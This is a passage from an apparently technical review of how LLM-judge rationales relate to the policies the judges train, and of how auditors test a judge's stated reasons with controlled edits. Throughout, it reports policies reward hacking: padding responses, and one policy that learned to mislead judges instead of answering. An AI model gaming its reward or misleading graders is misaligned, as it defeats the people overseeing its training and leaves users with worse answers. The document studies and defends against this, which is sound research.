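Rationale supervision usually makes a judge somewhat more accurate on stored preference pairs. But developers build judges to train policies, and a judge that is accurate on stored pairs can still train a bad policy. Several groups have therefore tested whether judges that give better reasons also produce better policies.

### Reward hacking

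Unlike the fixed responses in a stored dataset, a policy's responses change during training to suit the judge. Suppose a judge always picks the longer response, and the longer response is better in 75% of stored pairs. The judge is then 75% accurate, which would be a typical score on HelpSteer3. But a policy trained with this judge learns to pad its answers, and soon its longest responses are just the most padded ones, which the judge still prefers.

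This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting a fault in the preference model instead of writing better responses. To detect it, researchers often score the policy's responses with a stronger reference judge that is not used in training. If the preference model's scores keep rising while the reference judge's fall, the policy is probably reward hacking.

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores were better overall, but a higher score did not guarantee a better policy, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

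*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. Hacking is only one source of this gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some are harmless in training and a few help. Its measures, which weight errors by their harm, usually predict policy performance better than accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

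### Two judges with nearly equal accuracy

Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that have nearly the same benchmark scores. RRM-32B has much higher spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive factor.

| Measure | Benchmark | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy | RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
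| Accuracy | PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Spurious correctness | HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Spurious correctness | RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Spurious correctness | PPE-Preference | 62.4% | 36.9% |

They used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with identical settings. For every training prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with one written in advance by another model. The policy received a reward of +1 if its response won and −1 if it lost. A response much longer than the prewritten one also received −1, which ruled out the simplest way to exploit the judge, writing much longer responses.

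The reward rose steadily with both judges. The policy's average score on outside benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B but declined with RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues infer that the policy had learned to exploit irrelevant features that RRM-32B rewarded.

The decline was probably modest, although the paper calls it a collapse. The paper's correlations imply that the policy trained with RRM-32B finished at about 55 points, compared with 53.9 before training and 59.1 for the policy trained with Qwen3-14B. The RRM-32B policy seems to have gained a little and then lost most of the gain.

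The two judges differ in more than their reasons. RRM-32B is over twice as large and was trained as a reward model, while Qwen3-14B is a general model from the same family as the policy. Lai and colleagues didn't identify which features the policy exploited, so we can't tell whether someone reading RRM-32B's rationales could have predicted them.

### Policies from judges with supervised reasons

A closer comparison uses judges that start from the same model and differ only in training. Lai and colleagues trained five more Qwen3-8B policies, making six with the one trained by Qwen3-14B. Each policy had a different judge. The judges were 8B and 14B models in three versions: untrained, rewarded for correct verdicts only, and rewarded only when the verdict was correct and the rationale named the decisive factors. The policies were tested on eight benchmarks. Five cover mathematics, science, coding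 and following precise instructions, and a program can check their answers. The other three (WildBench, Arena-Hard-v2 and MultiChallenge) use language models as judges. The table averages the two groups separately.

| Judge used in training | All eight | Five with checkable answers | Three scored by model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, untrained | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
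| 8B, outcome only | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, reasons supervised | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, untrained | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, outcome only | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, reasons supervised | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Supervising the reasons led to a better policy than outcome-only training at both sizes and in both groups of benchmarks. The advantage on checkable answers is especially useful evidence, because a policy can't raise those scores by matching a model judge's preferences.

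But all of the improvement over the starting policy came from the benchmarks with model judges. On the other five, every policy scored slightly worse on average than before training. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the "alignment tax", a known tendency for preference training to reduce some of a model's specialised skills.

The individual results are also uneven. At 8B parameters, the policy trained with the judge whose reasons were supervised did worse than the one trained with the outcome-only judge on MultiChallenge (51.7 against 55.0) and on a test of following precise instructions (26.9 against 30.3). Lai and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

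### A correlation from seven judges

The same paper compares each policy's average score with its judge's accuracy and fidelity. Fidelity is the share of all pairs for which the judge gives both a correct verdict and an acceptable rationale. It correlated with policy performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark used to measure it, while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Lai and colleagues conclude that fidelity is a much better predictor.

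The comparison includes just seven judges, RRM-32B and the six Qwen3 judges. With seven independent judges, a correlation of 0.95 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.99, and one of 0.37 would have an interval of roughly −0.53 to 0.88. These judges aren't independent, though, because six of them are versions of two models.

One judge also accounts for most of accuracy's poor showing. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores without RRM-32B gives:

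| Benchmark | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B | Accuracy, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Fidelity is still ahead on all three benchmarks, but by much less. RRM-32B is a legitimate data point, and arguably the most interesting one, because its accuracy looked fine but the policy declined. However, it is only one case. The judges' accuracies on HelpSteer3 also ranged only from 72.9% to 76.3%, which made it hard for accuracy to predict anything.

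Across the six Qwen3 judges, fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlates at 0.84 with the policies' results on the three benchmarks graded by models, but at only 0.32 with their results on the five with checkable answers. Six judges are too few to establish a difference, but the gap raises the question of whether fidelity predicts better responses or responses that other models prefer.

### The Arena Hard results

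Wang, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with a larger policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave it a small amount of instruction training, then trained it further using either a judge that had learned only from verdicts or one that had also learned from human reasons. They evaluated the policies on Arena Hard v2, in which a model judge compares a policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline model.

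| Policy | Hard prompts | Interval | Creative writing | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with a judge | 12.61% | 11.0 to 13.9 | 41.12% | 38.8 to 43.3 |
| Outcome-only judge | 19.10% | 17.5 to 20.9 | 62.00% | 60.3 to 63.6 |
| Judge with supervised reasons | 21.22% | 19.6 to 23.4 | 69.08% | 67.5 to 71.0 |

The seven-point gain on creative writing is well outside the intervals, but the intervals for hard prompts overlap. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements that are easy to overlook, such as a word limit or a required story element. A judge that has learned to check for them would be harder to fool. This explanation fits the contrast between o3 and o3-mini in their advertising example.

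The judge with supervised reasons was also the more accurate of the two, so the better policy may reflect better verdicts in general. A developer could have detected that improvement without reading any rationales.

A later comparison didn't reproduce the advantage. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four judges from Gemma 3 12B and used each to train a small Qwen3 policy for 100 steps. The judges included one that used the reward from Wang, Liu and colleagues and one that used the bonus for good critiques from Wang, Wang and colleagues. Another used the new EnGRICH method, in which a helper model lists the points a good critique should cover and checks whether the judge's critique covers them correctly.

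| Judge used in training | Judge's average accuracy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome only | 67.4% | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Reward from Wang, Liu and colleagues | 66.6% | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Bonus from Wang, Wang and colleagues | 67.2% | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3% | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

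The judge trained with the reward from Wang, Liu and colleagues did no better than the outcome-only judge. But this wasn't a fair test of that reward, because it needs human reasons, which only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had. The other three judges learned from all 60,000.

EnGRICH produced the best policy on all three tests. Its policy was the only one to improve on the starting policy on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a response follows its instructions. EnGRICH's judge was also the most accurate of the four by about three points, so choosing a judge by accuracy would have given the same result here as choosing by critique quality.

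### Who scores the policy?

Much of this evidence relies on language models to judge which policy is better. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that such judgments can be badly wrong. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some to give only a score and others to reason first. They then used the Qwen3 judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

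| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge (100 is perfect) | Policies' scores from the reference judge by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with a list of criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasons first, learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasons first, learned from the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

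The score-only judges led to reward hacking, with policies earning nearly the maximum from the training judge while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it. Agreement with the reference judge on stored examples poorly predicted how well a judge's policies would score. The 4B judge that had learned from the reference judge's reasoning agreed less closely than either 14B judge did, yet policies trained with it scored far higher.

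When the researchers read the responses, they found that the Llama 3.1 8B policy had learned a consistent way to mislead judges into giving high scores, and used it instead of answering the requests. Until then, the results had looked like a strong argument for judges that reason well. The reference judge kept rewarding these responses even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against them.

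The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard v2 with GPT-4.1 as judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on one model judge or one benchmark.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found their clearest improvement on the same portion of the same benchmark. Nothing suggests that their policy misled the judge, and a rise from 62% to 69% is much less suspicious than a small model outscoring Gemini 2.5. But the policy could have raised its score by writing better stories or by persuading the judge more effectively, and someone would have to read a sample of the responses to tell which.

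Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reached nearly the opposite result about reasoning. They trained some judges of creative writing to reason before giving a verdict and others to give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on stored pairs at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. With 4B judges and a 4B policy, the policy's rating from the reference judge peaked at 961 when trained with the verdict-only judge and at 803 when trained with the reasoning judge. By the end of the run, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had no special training.

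The choice of reference judge may explain why the two studies disagree. Liu and colleagues used a reasoning model as the reference, and the successful judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used a 32B model that gives only a verdict and, like their verdict-only judges, had learned by imitating labels. In both studies, the judges that most resembled the reference did better, perhaps because they made the same mistakes. Raychev and colleagues also trained their two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning isn't the only difference between them. Their small follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

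### Useful verdicts without better reasons

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026) varied how a judge gives its verdicts and measured the effect on policies that answer medical and scientific questions. The judge checks a response against a list of criteria and either marks each one true or false or rates it from 0 to 10. Ratings led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b. But in 7 of 8 settings, the judge's critiques supported its ratings less often than they supported its true-or-false verdicts, and gpt-oss-20b was less accurate when it gave ratings.

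Ratings probably helped because they produce fewer ties. The policies were trained with GRPO, which uses only the differences between rewards in a group, so eight responses that all get 0.8 provide no training signal. If six get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Finer ratings separate more responses, which can outweigh a small loss of accuracy.

Judges that gave the verdict before the critique trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, even though those critiques couldn't have influenced the verdicts. The benefit came mostly from the weaker, 3-billion-parameter judge, perhaps because writing its inaccurate critiques first made its verdicts worse. With gpt-oss-20b, the two orders differed by less than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 in six of eight comparisons.

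A judge can also be useful without any training, by picking the best of several responses. The average gain over a single response was 7.8 points when the judge chose from four responses and 17.2 points when it chose from 40. The policies in the main training experiments had only 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded all the results.

### Do the reasons cause the improvement?

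In these training methods, the policy never receives the judge's reasons. Two judges that gave identical verdicts on every pair would train the same policy, even if one wrote careful analysis and the other wrote nonsense. Better reasons can therefore improve a policy only if they come with better verdicts on the responses the policy writes during training.

Better reasons plausibly predict a better preference model in use. A judge that finds real errors should keep finding them as the policy's responses change, while one that relies on tidy formatting will fail once every response is tidy. The rationales might reveal this difference even if stored pairs do not. The contrast between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B fits this account, as does the advantage that judges with supervised reasons have on checkable answers.

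The results also fit other explanations. Supervising the reasons usually made the judge more accurate too, which could be enough to improve the policy. Lai and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro to write or compile the reference reasons, so training may have moved the judges towards preferences that language models share, which would raise policy scores on benchmarks with model judges. A measure of fidelity could then predict policy scores even if the reasons had no effect on them.

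To separate these explanations, researchers could save the pairs that each judge compares during policy training and have people label a sample. If judges with better reasons are right more often on those pairs than judges with the same accuracy on stored pairs, then poor reasons would warn of errors that accuracy on stored pairs doesn't reveal. Raychev and colleagues note that their results can't show how often a judge and the reference agree on individual policy responses. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* checked judges' verdicts on responses collected during training against a majority vote of three stronger models instead of human labels.

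### When the policy reads the critique

Some systems pass the judge's text to the policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a judge wrote feedback on a response and the policy revised the response once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Li, Wang and colleagues gave critiques from several judges to two fixed models, which used them to revise answers to mathematics, coding and general questions. Critiques from the EnGRICH judge led to larger improvements than those from judges trained by the other methods.

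When the policy uses the judge's critique to revise its answer, the quality of the reasons matters directly, because acting on a false criticism can spoil a good answer. Faithfulness matters much less. If a critique correctly points out a miscalculation, the policy can fix it even if the judge actually rejected the answer for being too short.

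## How is a reason found by reading tested in an audit?

The advertising example may lead an auditor to suspect that o3-mini favours responses that state that they comply. The auditor can test this by editing responses and running the judge again.

### From a stated reason to an edit

The auditor needs a feature that someone can add or remove without rewriting the whole response. Judges' reasons are often too vague for this, so the auditor first has to translate them into something visible in the text, as in these invented examples:

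| Stated reason | Editable feature | Edit to the losing response | Edit to the winning response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B is clearer." | Gives the answer in its first sentence | Move the answer to the start | Move the answer to the end |
| "B is more trustworthy." | Names a source | Add a source | Delete the source |
| "B is more accurate." | Gives the right date | Correct the date | Change the date to a wrong one |
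| "B respects the limit." | States that it meets the limit | Add the statement | Delete the statement |

"Clearer" could also mean short sentences or numbered steps. Each needs its own test, because if an edit changes two features at once, the auditor can't tell which one mattered.

If the reason causes the reward model's preference, adding the feature to the losing response should help it, and removing the feature from the winning response should hurt it. Making both edits is useful because a rewriting model tends to tidy the text it edits, and tidier text may win more often regardless of the feature. Tidying could make adding the feature look helpful when it isn't, but it would reduce any harm from removing it.

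The judge then compares each edited response with its unedited opponent, in both orders and several times per order, writing new reasoning each time. The win rate is the share of runs in which the edited response wins.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) tested three small scalar reward models with edits of this kind. GPT-4o picked out the words in each response that bore on one of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness or verbosity, then edited around those words to make the preferred response worse or the other one better. In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred response vaguer lowered its score but didn't change which response won, whereas making it encourage cheating reversed the preference.

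Jiang and colleagues call an edit that reverses the preference a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual. A semifactual can still show that a quality counted against a response. The vaguer response lost points, though not enough to change the winner. Whether an edit reverses a preference also depends on how close the two responses were before the edit, so the change in score or win rate is a better measure of influence than the number of reversals.

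### Rewriting twice

Rewriting models often change more than they are instructed to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE*, using film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening letter affected a reward model's score. It should have had no effect. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that opening with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the difference almost certainly came from the typos.

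RATE solves this by rewriting the rewrite. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing their scores gives the right answer, 0.

Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of response y that has the feature, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. If R is the reward, each response contributes

δ = R( Re(Re(y, 0), 1) ) − R( Re(y, 0) ) if it had the feature originally,

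δ = R( Re(y, 1) ) − R( Re(Re(y, 1), 0) ) if it didn't.

The estimated effect is the average of δ over all responses. Averaging the two groups separately can also be useful, because removing a feature may lower the score more than adding it raises the score.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction. This holds if GPT-4o corrects typos whether it is adding the feature or removing it. It fails if adding safety warnings makes a response longer and removing them makes it shorter, because the two rewrites would still differ in length and the estimate would mix the effect of length with that of warnings. The second is that the side effects change the score by the same amount with or without the feature. A reward model that penalised typos only in formal responses would violate this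 assumption when the feature was formality.

For several scalar models that did well on RewardBench, simply comparing the scores of long and short responses gave a much larger effect of length than RATE's corrected estimate. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. However, they instructed their rewriter to change only length, so the result is better evidence about padding than about the extra information that long responses often contain.

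The method also works for models that compare two responses. For a generative judge, R can be the share of repeated runs in which a response beats a fixed opponent. The rewriting is cheap; doing it twice for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

### How often do plausible reasons pass?

A strong language model can read two responses and propose reasons why one scored higher. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o why a reward model had scored one response above the other in each of 300 pairs. Another model then added each proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. They measured how often reasons passed this test, which required the score to rise after the addition and fall after the removal, by any amount.

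They also trained three explainers, models of 4 to 12 billion parameters that learned from which reasons had passed earlier tests. These are the pass rates for both edits:

| Reward model | GPT-4o's reasons | Trained explainers' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 35.6% | 44.4% to 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% | 38.0% to 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 42.9% to 45.3% |

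Even the best explainer's reasons failed slightly more often than they passed. GPT-4o's reasons were much better at identifying the winner. When another model saw one of them and had to say which response the reason favoured, it picked the higher-scoring response 75% to 79% of the time. So a reason can identify the winner and still fail to predict how an edit will change the score.

He and colleagues don't report a pass rate for unrelated edits, so we can't tell how many of the successes were due to chance. A scalar score nearly always moves a little after an edit. If it moved at random, about half of the reasons would pass each edit and a quarter would pass both. GPT-4o's reasons passed the addition alone 46% to 50% of the time and the removal alone 44% to 47% of the time, which is no better than random movement. But the same reasons tended to pass both. For FsfairX, 35.6% passed both, compared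 with the roughly 20% expected if the two results were independent. This could happen if some of the reasons were real causes, or if some were impossible to edit and counted as failures twice. The paper doesn't make clear how it counted reasons that couldn't be edited.

Some edits also changed more than the intended feature. When a user asked, "Why are waves always on land?", the proposed reason was that the better response invited the user to specify the type of wave. The lower-scoring response ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The editor replaced this with a question about which type of wave the user meant, and the score rose from −4.2 to −1.7. Removing the question about the moon may have caused part of the rise.

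An auditor can reduce such problems by locating the relevant words before editing. In *RewardExplainer*, a model first quotes short phrases that show the feature, and the editor uses these phrases to guide the edit. On a sample of 50 pairs, a model grader scored removals 9.3 out of 10 on average with this step, and 8.0 when the editor was told directly to remove the feature. The step made little difference for additions.

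All three targets were scalar models and the reasons came from an outside reader, so the study doesn't show how often a generative judge's own stated reasons would pass. They might pass more often because they come from the model that made the choice, or less often if the judge has learned to write what annotators like to read.

### When the verdict varies from run to run

A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so any larger change after an edit is due to the edit. A judge that samples its reasoning can change its verdict even on an unedited pair. Suppose it picks each of two responses half the time. If the auditor runs it once before and once after an edit that has no effect, the verdict will still move in the expected direction 25% of the time.

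On easy pairs, the judge may pick the same winner in every run before and after the edit, which hides an influence that a scalar score would have revealed. The probability of the verdict letter usually doesn't reveal the influence either, because it tends to be close to 1 once the judge has written its conclusion. The auditor should therefore include pairs on which the judge's verdict varies between runs.

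Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, provide a suitable statistical test. For each pair, they record the model's confidence in the better response before a change, M, and after it, M′. The difference is ΔM = M − M′, and

effect size = mean of ΔM / standard deviation of ΔM.

If the change has no effect, a difference of +0.1 should be as likely as one of −0.1. The test therefore flips the sign of each difference at random, recomputes a t-statistic (the effect size times the square root of the number of pairs), and repeats this B times. If c of the random versions reach the observed value,

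p = (c + 1) / (B + 1).

If 24 of 9,999 repetitions reach the observed value, p = 0.0025. The test doesn't require the differences to follow a normal distribution, which is useful because Zang and colleagues found that they often didn't. An auditor can apply the same test to win rates.

Testing many reasons produces false alarms. If 20 reasons have no influence and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, one will probably pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that count as significant. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most αk/L, where α is the tolerated share, and counts the k smallest as significant. If the p-values for five reasons are 0.002, 0.012, 0.035, 0.20 and 0.60, and α is 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Only the first two reasons count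 as significant, although the third would have passed if tested alone. *Reward Auditor* uses a version that loosens the limits for groups of tests in which real effects seem common.

The study covers 26 reward models and ten kinds of change to prompts or responses. Three of the models are generative, though they are general models prompted to judge, not purpose-built reward models. The table gives the effect size wherever confidence fell significantly on ordinary chat requests:

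| Change | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated responses | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms in responses | None | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Markdown structure in responses | 0.31 | None | 0.17 |
| Longer responses | None | None | 0.21 |
| Irrelevant web link in prompt | None | 0.24 | None |
| Irrelevant username in prompt | None | None | 0.15 |

The judges had instructions to ignore style, formatting, language and length, so instructing a judge to ignore a feature doesn't guarantee that it will. Many scalar models had larger drops, often around 0.5 for translation.

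The details are less reliable. Translating and restructuring the responses together caused no significant fall in any of the three judges, which is hard to reconcile with the results for translation alone. Qwen3-8B's effect of 0.11 is reported as significant but a scalar model's 0.19 isn't, though the larger effect should give the smaller p-value if both models saw the same pairs. Zang and colleagues measured the judges' confidence by the probability of the verdict letter, and they acknowledge that their method suits continuous scores better than discrete verdicts.

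The test also doesn't quite match the question about a stated reason, because it detects changes that lower a model's confidence in the better response but not changes that raise it. An auditor who wants to know whether a feature has any influence needs a two-sided version.

### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor has a large file of verdicts and rationales from a judge like o3-mini. Every number in this example is invented.

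The auditor draws 200 rationales at random, and two people code them using an agreed list of reasons. Of these, 46 (23%) praise the winner for stating that it meets one of the user's requirements. The 95% confidence interval for the share among all the judge's rationales is about 18% to 29%.

To test the reason, the auditor picks 100 new pairs in which the losing response meets a requirement without saying so. A model rewrites each losing response in two ways. One version begins with a true statement that it meets the requirement, such as "Here are three slogans, each under 100 characters." The control begins with a sentence of similar length that makes no such claim, such as "Here are three slogans for your new product." Like the placebo badge in the label experiments by Tapwal and colleagues, the control shows how much the verdict changes when a sentence is added without the feature. Because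 the same model writes both versions, they should share most side effects of rewriting, as in RATE. A person checks a sample for other changes.

The judge compares each version with the unedited winner five times in each order. The auditor then takes another 100 pairs in which the winner already contains a statement of its compliance. The auditor replaces that statement with a neutral sentence in one version and, in the control, rewords it without changing its meaning.

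| Test | Win rate, control | Win rate, feature changed | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement added to the loser | 21% | 33% | +12 points | 6 to 18 |
| Statement removed from the winner | 84% | 75% | −9 points | −15 to −3 |

To compute the first interval, the auditor subtracts the control's win rate from the other version's for each pair. The 100 differences have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so

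standard error = 0.30 / √100 = 0.03,

interval = 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.03, or about 0.06 to 0.18.

The calculation uses a sample size of 100 pairs rather than 2,000 runs, because repeated runs on one pair provide little information about how the judge treats other pairs.

The original losers won 18% of their runs with no added sentence. Without the control, the auditor would have attributed the full 15-point increase to the statement, when 3 of those points came from adding an opening sentence, whatever it said.

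Both edits moved the win rate in the expected direction, and neither interval includes zero, so statements of compliance influence this judge. Because the result is an average, it doesn't establish that such a statement decided any particular verdict among the 46 whose rationales mention one. To check a single verdict, the auditor would have to remove the statement from that pair and run the judge on it many times.

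### Four possible results

The auditor tests three more features in the same way. Before starting, the auditor decides that an effect of less than 5 points in either direction is too small to matter. A feature counts as not influential only if its whole interval lies within that margin. An interval from −4 to 14 would mean the test was too small to show whether the feature matters. With a standard deviation of 0.30, 100 pairs give an interval of about 6 points either way and 400 pairs give about 3, so ruling out an influence usually takes more pairs than finding a large one.

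| Case | Feature | Rationales that mention it | Change in win rate when added | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and influential | Statement of compliance | 46 of 200 | 12 points (6 to 18) | Decide whether it is a merit, and correct the judge if not |
| Stated but not influential | Section headings | 90 of 200 | 1 point (−2 to 4) | Stop treating it as a cause, and look for other causes |
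| Influential but unstated | Padding | 0 of 200 | 15 points (9 to 21) | Correct the judge, and check the policy's responses for it |
| Neither | British spelling | 0 of 200 | 0 points (−3 to 3) | Record the result, and retest after retraining |

None of the 200 rationales mentions padding. If a share p of all the judge's rationales mentioned it, the chance of finding none in 200 would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1.5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1.5% of rationales mention padding. This does not limit how much padding influences the judge, and padding still has the largest effect of the four features.

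The bound is also looser for the verdicts that matter most, those that padding decided. If these were 10% of all verdicts, up to 15% of their rationales could mention padding without raising the overall rate above 1.5%. So the auditor should also read the rationales from runs in which padding reversed the verdict.

When a stated reason turns out to be influential, the rationales have helped find a real cause, but the auditor still has to decide whether it is a good one. A correct date should influence a verdict. A statement of compliance shouldn't when both responses comply. To correct the judge, a developer can add the unwanted feature to losing responses, keep the label that says they lost, and train on the new pairs. He and colleagues did this for their three scalar models and compared the results with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data:

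| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

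The targeted pairs helped FsfairX and RM-Mistral, though on RewardHackBench ordinary data accounted for more than half of the improvement. Skywork barely changed. After this kind of training, the auditor should repeat the edits as well as the reading, because a judge can stop mentioning a feature while still rewarding it.

When a stated reason fails its test, the feature may have no influence on the verdict, or the verdict may have had several sufficient causes. If a response gives both a wrong date and a wrong name, it may still lose every time after the date is corrected, even though the judge does penalise wrong dates. The auditor can check for this by testing the feature on pairs of responses that are otherwise nearly equal. If it has no effect there either, a developer who wants to change the judge's verdicts shouldn't spend effort on it, and users shouldn't see it presented as the explanation,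 though the statement itself may still be true and useful to them.

An unstated influence is the most dangerous result for a developer who monitors a judge by reading its reasoning, because reading would not have revealed the padding. The policy may still learn to exploit such a feature, so the developer should track it in the policy's responses during training. Zang and colleagues offer some evidence that these weaknesses carry over from reward models to the policies trained with them. They trained policies with ten reward models, both with and without changes like the ones in their audit. The reward models with larger falls in confidence produced policies that suffered more from the changes, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, they had chosen five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to inflate a correlation.

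Rationales can't suggest features they never mention, so the auditor needs other sources of ideas. Known biases such as length, formatting and author labels are a sensible start, and for open-weight judges a probe may suggest others. Automated searches can find stranger ones. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model repeatedly propose and refine possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often favours responses with hallucinated content or redundant spacing, which a judge is unlikely to cite as a reason for its choice.

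### Accounts from OpenAI

OpenAI has described two investigations of its own reward signals. Neither account mentions reading a judge's rationales, but both show how a laboratory can go from suspecting a fault to finding it.

The first audit, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), followed a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, was later found to produce 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs that mentioned the creatures higher, in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI removed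 the signal and filtered creature words from the training data.

The comparison used outputs for the same task, but those outputs could differ in more than whether they mentioned goblins. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and OpenAI had designed the signal to reward playfulness, so the reward may have favoured either goblins themselves or the style that came with them. Replacing "goblin" with an equally playful word and scoring the output again would distinguish the two. Either way, the policy earned more reward for outputs with goblins, which was enough to justify removing the signal.

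The other investigation produced something closer to a rationale. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI trained a model to write rubrics that describe what a scalar reward model prefers. A judge compares responses using only the rubric, and the rubric scores higher the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. One rubric, for a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, ranked concrete output such as code or lists above accuracy, and rated such output highly even when it had minor errors. It also listed a preference for accepting the user's premise. Another, for a reward model that compares web pages, ranked visual layout above working features. The researchers found a pair in which that reward model had preferred an attractive page with broken buttons.

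For the model trained on ordinary users' preferences, judges given the rubrics agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time, so the rubrics leave many of its choices unexplained. Agreement also can't show that the reward model uses the rubrics' criteria, because a different feature could favour the same responses. Sodhi and colleagues don't report editing responses to check this. For the web pages, someone could easily break the buttons on a working page without changing its appearance, then see whether the score falls.
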